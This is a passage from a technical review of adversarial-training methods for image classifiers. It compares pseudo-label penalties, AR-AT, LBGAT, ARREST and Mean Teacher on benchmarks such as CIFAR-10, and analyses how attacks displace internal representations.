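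Nearly all the improvement comes from fewer labelling errors. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, replacing the ordinary labelling network with a semi-supervised one raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 48.7%. Blending the targets and continuing to train the labelling network together added only 0.8 points. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the labels, replacing the network added 8.3 points, and the other two changes together added 0.6.

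### When adversarial training corrects the labels

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when some pseudo-labels are wrong. *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) tested this on handwritten digits that rotate gradually to 60 degrees. A network learns from labelled upright digits, then labels a slightly rotated batch, trains on those labels, and so on through 21 batches. With ordinary training at every step, clean accuracy on the most rotated digits was 90.1% and robust accuracy was 6.0%. With adversarial training from the ninth batch onwards, they were 96.7% and 88.9%. On the same pseudo-labels, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in every batch except the earliest, where nearly all the labels were correct.

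A one-dimensional example in the paper shows how this can happen. The inputs of two classes form bell curves around $-\mu$ and $+\mu$, so the best threshold between them is 0. The pseudo-labels come from an older classifier whose threshold $w$ is slightly to one side. Ordinary training can fit these labels perfectly by putting the new threshold at $w$ too. Under attack, every input within $\epsilon$ of the threshold counts as an error, so adversarial training places the threshold where fewer inputs lie nearby. It can move the threshold by up to $\epsilon$ with no extra penalty for the inputs it crosses, because they already count as errors. Inputs are rarest midway between the classes, so the threshold moves towards 0. For $w=0.3$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the new threshold is 0.1. With $\mu=1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, this reduces the error on the true labels from 4.3% to 2.5%, close to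 the lowest possible 2.3%.

This is consistent with the losses on CIFAR-100, because the digit experiments compare two kinds of training on the same wrong labels, whereas the CIFAR-100 experiment adds wrong labels to one kind of training. Adversarial training can lose accuracy as errors accumulate and still lose less than ordinary training would, as it did in Uesato and colleagues' experiments. The distance of the mislabelled images from the boundary also matters. The threshold can move only by $\epsilon$, so adversarial training corrects mistakes in a narrow band near the boundary. When a network trained on few labels confuses two similar classes in CIFAR-100, many of the mislabelled images probably lie much further than 8/255 from the correct boundary.

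The correction also affects which images to discard. Keeping more of the uncertain images hurt ordinary self-training on the digits but helped adversarial self-training. Discarding 5% of images instead of 10% raised the adversarial method's clean accuracy to 97.2% and its robust accuracy to 90.4%. A high confidence threshold may therefore remove some of the images that help adversarial training most.

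### Semi-supervised work since 2025

Better pseudo-labels also account for much of the gain in WSCAT, a more recent method from Zhang, Wu and Yang's *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025). WSCAT takes its pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method whose teacher is a running average of the trained network's weights. It also changes the attack. Besides increasing the KL divergence, the attack moves the representation of the perturbed input away from those of images with the same predicted class, to disturb more of the features that an attacker could exploit.

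With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a wide network, WSCAT had 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.9% for robust self-training. Its accuracy was 21.9% against 16.6% on CIFAR-100, and 7.3% against 3.7% on a hundred classes of low-resolution ImageNet photographs. To see how much the pseudo-labels contributed, Zhang, Wu and Yang also ran WSCAT with pseudo-labels from ordinary training. They scored each version by the harmonic mean of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under four attacks.

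| Dataset | Robust self-training | WSCAT, ordinary pseudo-labels | WSCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 5.7 | 7.1 | 10.6 |

The better labels account for 44% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 and 72% on ImageNet. As labelling gets harder, more of the gain comes from reducing label errors and less from the new attack.

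Other recent work tries to reduce the number of extra images. Researchers now often generate these images with diffusion models, and one earlier system used 100 million of them to reach about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) group images by their representations and favour those near the boundaries between groups. They report almost the same robust accuracy with five to ten times fewer extra images and three to four times less total training time.

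This selection favours images on which the network is unsure, which FixMatch's threshold would leave out. The pseudo-labels of these images are also the most likely to be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues mix them with images far from any boundary to keep the network from overfitting to the uncertain ones. On SVHN, a tenth of the generated images, chosen this way, was about as useful as the full set.

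## Which of the two predictions is allowed to move

A hard pseudo-label passes no gradient back to the clean prediction, but the TRADES penalty does. The network can therefore lower the penalty either by correcting the perturbed prediction or by making the clean prediction more like the wrong one. Waseda and colleagues argue that the second option reduces accuracy, and their method, asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training (AR-AT), blocks it with a stop-gradient.

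### Splitting the penalty in two

AR-AT compares representations instead of predictions. Let $z$ be the representation of the clean input, $z'$ that of the perturbed input, and $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ the stop-gradient. Any distance $D$ between the two can be split as

$$D(z',z)=\tfrac12\big[D(z',\mathrm{sg}(z))+D(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z)\big].$$

Both sides have the same value, but the gradient on the right is half as large, which a larger penalty weight makes up for. Waseda and colleagues call the first term purification, because it moves the perturbed representation towards the clean one, and the second corruption, because it moves the clean representation towards one that the attack has distorted.

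Suppose one unit responds to cat ears, with an activation of 1.0 on a clean picture and 0.2 on the perturbed one. The first term raises the 0.2 and the second lowers the 1.0. Either term alone can bring the distance to zero, but if only the second acts, the unit no longer detects ears in clean pictures.

The KL divergence in TRADES splits in a similar way. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that it trains a network exactly as the sum of two other losses would, a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels. In TRADES, the squared error moves the clean prediction and the cross-entropy moves the perturbed one. With $p$ for the clean and $q$ for the perturbed probabilities, the gradient on the $j$-th clean logit is

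$$p_j\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big).$$

In the earlier TRADES example, $p=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$, $q=(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.1)$ and the first class is the true one. The gradients are:

| Part of the loss | Logits it acts on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | Clean | $(-0.30,\,0.20,\,0.10)$ |
| KL through the clean prediction | Clean | $(0.25,\,-0.22,\,-0.02)$ |
| KL through the perturbed prediction | Perturbed | $(-0.30,\,0.30,\,0)$ |

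Gradient descent moves against these gradients, so the label raises the clean logit of the true class and the penalty lowers it. At the usual penalty weight of 6, the penalty's gradient on that logit is 1.47, almost five times as large as the label's. Its gradient on the perturbed logit of the true class is $-1.80$, so it raises that logit. Both predictions come from the same model parameters, so the outcome depends on how these effects combine.

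In a single linear layer, the purification and corruption terms combine harmlessly. Waseda and colleagues use such a layer to explain corruption, with $z=W^{\top}x$ and $z'=z+W^{\top}\delta$. For the squared distance, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $2(x+\delta)(W^{\top}\delta)^{\top}$ for the purification term and $-2x(W^{\top}\delta)^{\top}$ for the corruption term. When they are added, the parts that contain the clean image cancel. The remaining gradient, $2\delta(W^{\top}\delta)^{\top}$, only weakens the layer's response to the perturbation. Any harm from the full penalty must therefore arise in a deeper, nonlinear network, where the cancellation is no longer exact. Only measurements can show how large that harm is.

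### Measuring the conflict

Two losses conflict when their gradients have a negative inner product, so a small step that lowers one tends to raise the other. Waseda and colleagues compared the gradient of the distance penalty with that of the classification loss, the sum of the cross-entropies on clean and perturbed inputs. With the plain penalty, the cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed near zero throughout training, and over 40% of the parameters received opposing gradients. Training on the corruption term alone produced strong conflict. With the purification term alone, the average similarity for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.06 to 0.68.

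"Conflict" is a strong word for the plain penalty, because two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and would oppose each other on about half the parameters. When Waseda and colleagues varied the batch size, the gradients did so on around 50% of parameters. The plain penalty's gradient thus seems mostly unrelated to the classification gradient, as one would expect if the penalty adds a helpful term, which the stop-gradient keeps, to a harmful one.

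*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) deals with a related conflict, between the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses. When the two gradients point in sufficiently different directions, it turns the clean gradient towards the adversarial one before updating the weights, leaving the losses themselves unchanged.

### Why the stop-gradient needs separate normalisation

Reducing conflict alone did not make AR-AT more accurate. Waseda and colleagues tested the stop-gradient with and without separate batch normalisation for clean and perturbed inputs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

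| Version | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 82.93 / 46.50 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.70 / 20.72 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 / 45.21 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 61.82 / 19.76 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 / 47.96 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 62.72 / 24.32 |
| Both | 85.51 / 49.30 | 88.27 / 47.98 | 67.04 / 22.25 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

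The stop-gradient alone made ResNet-18 slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. In networks with separate normalisation, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 5.2 points and changed robust accuracy by between $-0.2$ and $+1.3$ points. Most of the extra robustness comes from separate normalisation, and the stop-gradient mainly helps clean accuracy.

For each channel in a network, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from the activations and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If a channel averages 1.0 on clean inputs and 0.2 on perturbed ones, the shared mean is 0.6, which centres neither group. Waseda and colleagues call this the mixture distribution problem. They argue that a stop-gradient makes it worse because removing the corruption term weakens the penalty, which lets the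 clean and perturbed representations move further apart. They measured a larger distance between the representations with the stop-gradient, and steadier batch means when clean and perturbed inputs were normalised separately.

The idea that clean and perturbed images come from two different distributions goes back to *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), which introduced separate normalisation for them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues dispute this idea in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy on both kinds of input and no consistency penalty. They gave the two kinds of input either separate means and standard deviations or separate learned scales and shifts. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

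| What the two kinds of input have separately | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Means and standard deviations | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Scales and shifts | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Separate scales and shifts are enough at either perturbation limit, but separate statistics lose more than half the benefit at the larger one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that clean and perturbed inputs have nearly the same means and standard deviations under the same scales and shifts. On an ordinary network, random noise changed these statistics about as much as an attack of the same size. They propose instead that the network is learning two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and that separate parameters are one way to reduce the conflict between them. Giving each task its own final linear layer also helped, but less, reaching 16.50% accuracy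 under AutoAttack at 16/255.

This result weakens Waseda and colleagues' explanation but not their ablation. A large distance between the two representations of each image doesn't imply different batch means, because the differences can cancel over many images. AR-AT separates both the statistics and the scales and shifts, so its results cannot show which separation the stop-gradient depends on. Separating only the scales and shifts in AR-AT would settle the question.

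A consistency penalty can also reconcile the two tasks without separate normalisation layers. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added a KL penalty to the network with shared normalisation, accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, about as high as with separate normalisation. Clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%.

AR-AT needs its second set of normalisation layers only during training. At test time it uses the set trained on perturbed inputs for every image, so there is no need to detect whether an image has been attacked. The two sets give very different results even though all other weights are the same. With the set for perturbed inputs, ResNet-18 had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. With the set for clean inputs, it had 92.84% and 1.98%.

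### The predictor network

AR-AT also places a small network $h$, the predictor, between the perturbed representation and its target. The penalty becomes $D(h(z'),\mathrm{sg}(z))$, so $h$ learns to reconstruct the clean representation from the perturbed one. The predictor has two linear layers, and its hidden layer is a quarter as wide as the representation. It is not used for classification.

The perturbed representation of an image keeps changing during training because each attack depends on the current weights and on a random start. A predictor can adjust to some of these changes, so the classifier doesn't have to adjust to all of them. Waseda and colleagues found that adding the predictor reduced both the change in perturbed representations from one epoch to the next and the size of the gradients.

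The predictor raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 86.29% and robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 51.46% to 52.40%. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points. Without the stop-gradient, adding the predictor to separate normalisation slightly lowered both accuracies on CIFAR-10.

### AR-AT compared with other methods

The full loss, with $f_{\mathrm{c}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{c}}$ for the output and representation under the clean set of normalisation layers, is

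$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\mathrm{c}}(x),y\big)+\gamma\,D\big(h(z'),\mathrm{sg}(z_{\mathrm{c}})\big).$$

The distance $D$ is the cosine distance, and its weight $\gamma$ is 30 for ResNet-18 and 100 for the wide network. The weight $\alpha$ equals the clean training accuracy in the previous epoch, and $\beta=1-\alpha$. At 80% accuracy, the perturbed inputs get a weight of 0.8 and the clean ones 0.2. The final version applies the penalty to several layers near the end of the network, each with its own predictor. Using all of these layers instead of only the last raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points on ResNet-18 and 1.9 on the wide network, with little change in robustness.

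Waseda and colleagues compared AR-AT with plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART (a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified images), LBGAT and ARREST. The last two take their targets from a second network. The cells again show clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The ARREST figures come from its original paper.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, wide |
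|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 83.77 / 42.42 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 59.83 / 23.94 |
| TRADES | 81.25 / 48.54 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 57.61 / 26.88 |
| MART | 82.15 / 47.83 | 86.10 / 49.11 | 54.54 / 26.04 | 57.75 / 24.89 |
| LBGAT | 85.00 / 48.85 | 88.19 / 52.56 | 65.87 / 23.19 | 68.17 / 26.92 |
| ARREST | 86.63 / 46.14 | 90.24 / 50.20 | – | 73.05 / 24.32 |
| AR-AT | 87.82 / 49.02 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 72.51 / 24.18 |
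| AR-AT, averaged weights | 86.44 / 50.28 | 90.06 / 54.03 | 67.17 / 24.36 | 72.37 / 27.31 |

AR-AT's advantage is mostly in clean accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it beats TRADES by 6.6 points on clean images and by 0.5 points under AutoAttack, but the 0.5-point difference is about as large as AR-AT's own spread over five runs. On the wide network, it is less robust than both TRADES and LBGAT. Training with a perturbation limit of 9/255 made the wide network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy. It then had about the same robust accuracy as LBGAT on CIFAR-10 (52.60% against 52.49%) and still led by about 1.5 points in clean accuracy (89.83% against 88.28%).

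The last row is a less even comparison because only AR-AT averaged weights over training, which improves robustness in general. The plain baseline also looks weak. Yu et al. and Wu et al. both got about 48% under AutoAttack from the same kind of network at its best checkpoint, compared with 42.42% here, so part of the gap to plain adversarial training may be due to robust overfitting.

On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at higher resolution, AR-AT had 88.66% clean and 59.28% robust accuracy. MART was slightly more robust, at 59.89%, but its clean accuracy was only 84.07%. AR-AT took 15% longer to train than plain adversarial training, and TRADES took 51% longer. AR-AT depends on batch normalisation, which most transformers lack, and Waseda and colleagues leave open whether separate layer normalisation would work as well.

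They also applied the same changes to TRADES. Their version uses separate normalisation and a stop-gradient on the clean prediction, reverses the arguments of the KL divergence and adds a cross-entropy on perturbed inputs. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged (48.54% and 48.58%). Without separate normalisation, clean accuracy fell to 80.90%, but robust accuracy rose to 49.93%.

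### A second network as the target

The clean prediction can also come from a network with its own weights. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, first trained a standard network on clean images and froze it. They then trained a robust network so that its logits on perturbed inputs matched the frozen network's logits on the clean ones, using squared error and no labels. LBGAT, the version they prefer, trains both networks at once:

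$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|r(x')-s(x)\big\|_2^2+\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x),y\big),$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the logits of the robust and the standard network, and the cross-entropy applies the softmax first.

LBGAT has no stop-gradient, so the squared error also updates the standard network and moves the target towards the robust network's output. This seems to have improved robustness, though clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, accuracy against 20-step PGD was 30.20% with a frozen target and 34.30% with the moving one, while clean accuracy fell from 67.72% to 66.29%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 55.40% to 56.60% and clean accuracy fell from 89.00% to 87.08%. The frozen target came from an ensemble of two large networks and the moving one from a ResNet-18, so the comparison changes the target's architecture as well as whether it moves. Still, the results fit poorly with the view that any movement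 of the clean prediction is harmful.

LBGAT's second network diverts the corruption term into weights that the robust classifier doesn't use, rather than stopping it. The suggestion by Waseda and colleagues that a second network works like a stop-gradient combined with separate normalisation is therefore only partly right for LBGAT. When Cui, Liu and colleagues made the two networks share all their convolutions and kept only the normalisation separate, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.03% to 64.89% on clean images and from 27.05% to 24.02% under AutoAttack. AR-AT, which has a stop-gradient, improved when its two branches shared layers.

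LBGAT, too, gains mainly in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Cui, Liu and colleagues measured 70.03% clean accuracy for LBGAT and 56.50% for TRADES, but almost equal accuracy under AutoAttack (27.05% and 26.87%). They argue that an ordinary classifier better captures which classes resemble each other. For example, it may confuse a dog with a cat, but rarely with a truck.

ARREST, from *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023), keeps its target frozen. The robust network starts from the weights of a standard one and trains on perturbed inputs for 20 epochs. The loss is cross-entropy plus 50 times the angular distance between the new network's representation of the perturbed input and the standard network's representation of the clean input.

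Every update on perturbed inputs changes the weights that also process clean ones, so the robust network's clean representation can drift even when the target is frozen. During the first ten epochs, ARREST therefore measures the angle between this representation and the standard network's. If the angle exceeds 30 degrees, ARREST replaces the perturbed input with the clean image plus random noise. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, the parts of ARREST contributed as follows.

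| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial, random start | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Start from standard weights | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| With the distance penalty | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| With the noise rule | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| With both (ARREST) | 90.24% | 50.20% |

Most of the gain in robustness came from the starting point and the short training, before any penalty was added. The penalty added 1.5 points under AutoAttack, and the noise rule raised only clean accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues also tried using the standard network's logits as the target, as in LBGAT, and got 87.45% clean and 49.62% robust accuracy. Matching representations gave higher clean and robust accuracy, perhaps because it constrains the network more tightly.

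When the teacher's prediction is frozen and comes first in the KL divergence, the squared-error part of the divergence has no effect, because it would change only the teacher. Cui, Tian and colleagues alter the loss so that this part always contributes to training. *D2R* (2025) adds a separate squared error to the KL divergence between its guide network and the network it trains.

### An average of past weights

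A teacher can also come from the trained network itself. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, use Mean Teacher, whose weights $\theta_t$ follow those of the trained network, $\theta_s$:

$$\theta_t\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_t+(1-\eta)\,\theta_s,\qquad \eta=0.999.$$

The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus the squared difference between the network's prediction on the perturbed input and the teacher's prediction on the clean input. No gradient reaches the teacher, but its prediction still moves slowly because its weights are a running average of the network's. With about 390 updates per epoch on CIFAR-10, this average reaches back roughly two and a half epochs. The squared-difference penalty starts at epoch 100 of 200, when robust overfitting normally begins. Starting it at the first epoch lowered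 clean accuracy by 4.1 points.

On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose 3.79 points, from 46.96% to 50.75%, and clean accuracy hardly changed (83.62% and 83.56%). The final gap between training and test robust accuracy shrank from 42.05 to 17.41 points. With TRADES as the base method, which already has a consistency penalty, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.59 points.

Averaging the weights accounts for little of this. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the current network as its own teacher, the gap between training and test images was almost as small, and robust accuracy eventually reached a similar level. They credit the consistency penalty with reducing robust overfitting, and the averaging with a slight further gain in robustness. Temporal ensembling, which averages past predictions instead of weights, reached 50.30% in their comparison.

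Mean Teacher thus improves robustness without changing clean accuracy, whereas LBGAT and AR-AT mostly improve clean accuracy and leave robustness about the same. One likely reason is that a teacher made by averaging robust networks shares their weaknesses on clean images, while a standard network doesn't. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that earlier consistency methods mainly address robust overfitting and do little to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

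### How far a fixed pseudo-label resembles a stop-gradient

A pseudo-label and a stop-gradient both hold the target constant within each update, so the corruption term disappears and the gradient reaches the weights only through the perturbed input. When the prediction is confident, both methods produce almost the same gradient on the perturbed logits.

The two targets behave differently once the weights are updated. A target under a stop-gradient is a fresh output of the current network, so it shifts slightly whenever the weights change. A pseudo-label that the network recomputes for each batch stays the same until the most probable class changes, then switches to the new class. If the clean prediction moves from $(0.48,\,0.47,\,0.05)$ to $(0.47,\,0.48,\,0.05)$, the soft target changes by 0.01 in two entries, while the pseudo-label switches from the first class to the second. A confidence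 threshold prevents such switches by excluding uncertain images. A pseudo-label from a separate classifier, as in robust self-training, never changes, so later training can neither corrupt nor correct it.

Pseudo-labels also apply only to the output, so they cannot take the place of the clean representation in AR-AT or ARREST.

Neither device keeps the clean prediction fixed. The same weights process the clean and perturbed images, so training the perturbed prediction towards a wrong target can make both predictions worse. AR-AT guards against this with a cross-entropy on clean inputs, and ARREST does so with its noise rule. A pseudo-label penalty relies on its base loss for the same protection, which includes a clean cross-entropy in TRADES but not in plain adversarial training.

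## What the penalty does to internal representations

The pseudo-label penalty compares only outputs, but Li and colleagues claim that it also "implicitly suppresses the distortion of representation in latent space". Latent space is the space of all possible representations, and in ResNet-18 it has 512 dimensions, one for each activation in the last layer before the logits. Some methods, such as AR-AT, penalise distances in this space directly. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) also does this, replacing the KL term of TRADES with the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features. The pseudo-label penalty can affect the representation only through the final linear layer, and linear algebra shows how much of the distortion that layer passes on to the logits.

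### Measuring distortion

The plain distance $\|z'-z\|_2$ between the clean representation $z$ and the perturbed one $z'$ means little by itself, because a network can change its scale. Multiplying every activation by 0.1 and every last-layer weight by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but makes every distance ten times smaller. Relative displacement corrects for this by dividing by the typical distance between two clean images:

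$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i\|z'_i-z_i\|_2}{\mathrm{median}_{i\ne j}\,\|z_i-z_j\|_2}.$$

At a value of 0.1, the attack moves an image by a tenth of the distance between two typical images.

Cosine similarity, $z\cdot z'/(\|z\|\,\|z'\|)$, ignores scale but changes when all representations shift together. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a similarity of 0. Adding 10 to each activation gives $(11,10)$ and $(10,11)$, which have a similarity of 0.995, but leaves relative displacement unchanged. The bias of the last layer can cancel such a shift, so two networks with identical predictions can have very different cosine similarities.

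A further measure compares the spread within classes to the distance between them:

$$\frac{\sum_i\|z_i-\mu_{y_i}\|_2^2}{\sum_i\|\mu_{y_i}-\mu\|_2^2},$$

where $\mu_y$ is the mean representation of class $y$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean. If this ratio is higher for perturbed inputs than for clean ones, the attack blurs the classes. The ratio doesn't follow individual images, so it needs a displacement measure beside it. Suppose class means lie about 10 apart and images lie about 1 from their own mean. An attack that moves each image by 2 has a relative displacement of only about 0.2, yet it pushes images well outside the usual spread of their class.

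Two-dimensional plots can't replace these numbers. If a displacement is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, projecting it onto a plane keeps on average 2/512 of its squared length, or about 6% of its length. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE mainly preserve which points are neighbours, so cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters don't reliably reflect the original distances. If the perturbed images land in the right cluster, the plot suggests that they keep their class, but it doesn't show how far they moved.

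### A small latent shift protects the prediction

The last layer computes the logits as $\ell=Wz+b$, with a weight matrix $W$ and a bias $b$. The bias cancels when one subtracts the clean logits from the perturbed ones, so

$$\|\ell'-\ell\|_2=\|W(z'-z)\|_2\le\|W\|_2\,\|z'-z\|_2.$$

The norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. The difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times this bound. If the predicted class leads every other class by at least $m$ on the clean image, the prediction therefore cannot change as long as

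$$\|z'-z\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|W\|_2}.$$

With a norm of 2 and a lead of 4, any shift shorter than 1.41 is safe. This is a good reason to want stable representations. However, proving robustness requires showing that the largest shift any allowed perturbation can cause is below this bound, and PGD finds only some of those perturbations.

### Matching outputs leaves most directions free

Two inputs can produce the same outputs from different internal representations. Suppose a two-class model has three activations, and the first two are the logits. The representation $(3,1,0)$ gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. $(3,1,10)$ gives the same probabilities because the last layer does not use the third activation, and $(8,6,0)$ does too because adding a constant to all logits does not change the softmax output. A consistency penalty on the outputs is therefore zero for $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,1,10)$,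 although their cosine similarity is only 0.30.

The same counting works for ResNet-18. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and ten logits have at most nine independent differences. Each difference is a linear function of the 512 activations, so at least $512-9=503$ independent directions leave every probability unchanged. The penalty therefore does not change when the attack moves the representation along them. With 100 classes, there are at least 413 such directions.

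Even in the other nine directions, the penalty can be weak. For a small shift $\Delta z$, the KL divergence between the clean prediction $p$ and the perturbed one is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta z^{\top}W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W\,\Delta z.$$

The matrix in the middle shrinks as the prediction becomes confident. With two classes, the penalty reduces to $\tfrac12p_1p_2$ times the squared change in the difference between the logits. The product $p_1p_2$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same shift in the logits produces a penalty about 25 times smaller at 0.99. FixMatch-style pseudo-labels apply only to confident images, where the divergence constrains the representation least.

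A hard pseudo-label constrains the perturbed representation even less. Its loss on the perturbed input is $-\log q_{\hat y}$, which does not contain the clean representation. Any perturbed representation far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary makes this loss small, however far it lies from the clean one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed representation is $W^{\top}(q-t)$, where $t$ is the one-hot pseudo-label. The entries of $q-t$ sum to zero, so this gradient lies in the span of the nine directions that affect the probabilities.

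Li and colleagues' claim could still be true in practice. The earlier layers produce all 512 activations from shared weights, so making those layers less sensitive in nine directions may also reduce their sensitivity in the others. That would be a side effect of training, since the loss does not require it.

The claim also need not be true for classification to be robust, because movement in the 503 free directions cannot change the predicted class. The claim does matter when someone reuses the representation, for example by training a new last layer for another task or searching for similar images. A new last layer may depend on directions that the original one did not use.

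### Collapse to a constant

A network can reduce the consistency penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same representation, just as it can by producing a constant output. The displacement is then zero and the cosine similarity is 1. Hard pseudo-labels do not prevent this, because if the constant prediction is confident, every image receives the same pseudo-label and the perturbed inputs match it. If the prediction is uncertain, no image passes the threshold and the penalty is again zero.

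The classification term discourages collapse, because a constant prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 10=2.30$ on ten equally common classes. This works only while the penalty weight is moderate. In the earlier TRADES example, the clean cross-entropy was 0.357 and the KL divergence 0.208. A weight of 6 gives a total loss of 1.61, well below 2.30, but a weight of 10 would give 2.44. If every image had these values, a constant output would then have the lower loss.

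The classification term does not prevent collapse within a class. A network can satisfy both the classification and consistency terms by mapping all cats to one point and all dogs to another, which discards every difference among cats and among dogs. This does not harm classification, but it leaves little in the representation for any other use.

### Measured displacement

Recent measurements agree with the algebraic result that internal and output changes need not match. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares the change in the logits under attack with the change in a matrix representing the network's internal computation for an image. On three deep ImageNet networks, most of the internal change did not show up in the output.

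In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) give the most detailed comparison of displacement across training methods. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, three with ordinary training and 45 with adversarial training that used three kinds of single-step attack at five perturbation limits. They then measured relative displacement in the last hidden layer for 1,000 test digits, and counted how often an image's clean version was among the ten clean images nearest to its perturbed version.

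The attacks differ in how they scale the gradient. FGSM, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the full limit $\epsilon$. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues label $\ell_\infty$ divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the most sensitive pixel moves by $\epsilon$ and the rest move less. Networks trained on the $\ell_\infty$ attack lost the least accuracy when tested on it, but they had the largest displacement averaged over all three attacks, 0.233 at the highest limit. Only 30% of perturbed images still had their clean version among the ten neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and latent stability.

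They also point out a simpler cause of the reversal, which is that the $\ell_\infty$ attack is weak. At the same nominal limit, an undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy to FGSM and only 5.5 to the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Under FGSM at the highest limit, the two measures rank all the networks the same way.

| Training | Accuracy lost to FGSM | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
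| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Training on the $\ell_\infty$ attack removed 28% of the displacement but only 16% of the accuracy loss, whereas training on FGSM removed 50% of the displacement and 62% of the accuracy loss. A defence can therefore reduce the displacement of the representation by a larger fraction than the accuracy loss, as one would expect if much of the displacement is in directions that do not affect the last layer's output.

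These displacements call for some caution because Ismalej and colleagues computed them in a three-dimensional embedding instead of the original 64 dimensions. The embedding method also links each clean image to its perturbed version, which may pull close pairs closer. The networks are also tiny, and the attacks use a single step.

Adversarial training did not increase displacement above that of an ordinary network in any of the 45 combinations of training method, limit and attack, and none of these networks had a consistency penalty. Plain adversarial training therefore already makes representations more stable. This result is the most relevant to Li and colleagues' claim, because a reduction in displacement under a pseudo-label penalty would be evidence for the penalty only if the comparison network was trained on the same attacks without it.

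*Beyond False Stability* (2026) adds random noise to clean and attacked images and measures how far their representations drift in models that link images with text. In an undefended model, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise and much more under strong noise, so a test with weak noise alone would have made the attacked images look more stable. In two adversarially trained models, clean and attacked images drifted almost equally at every noise level.

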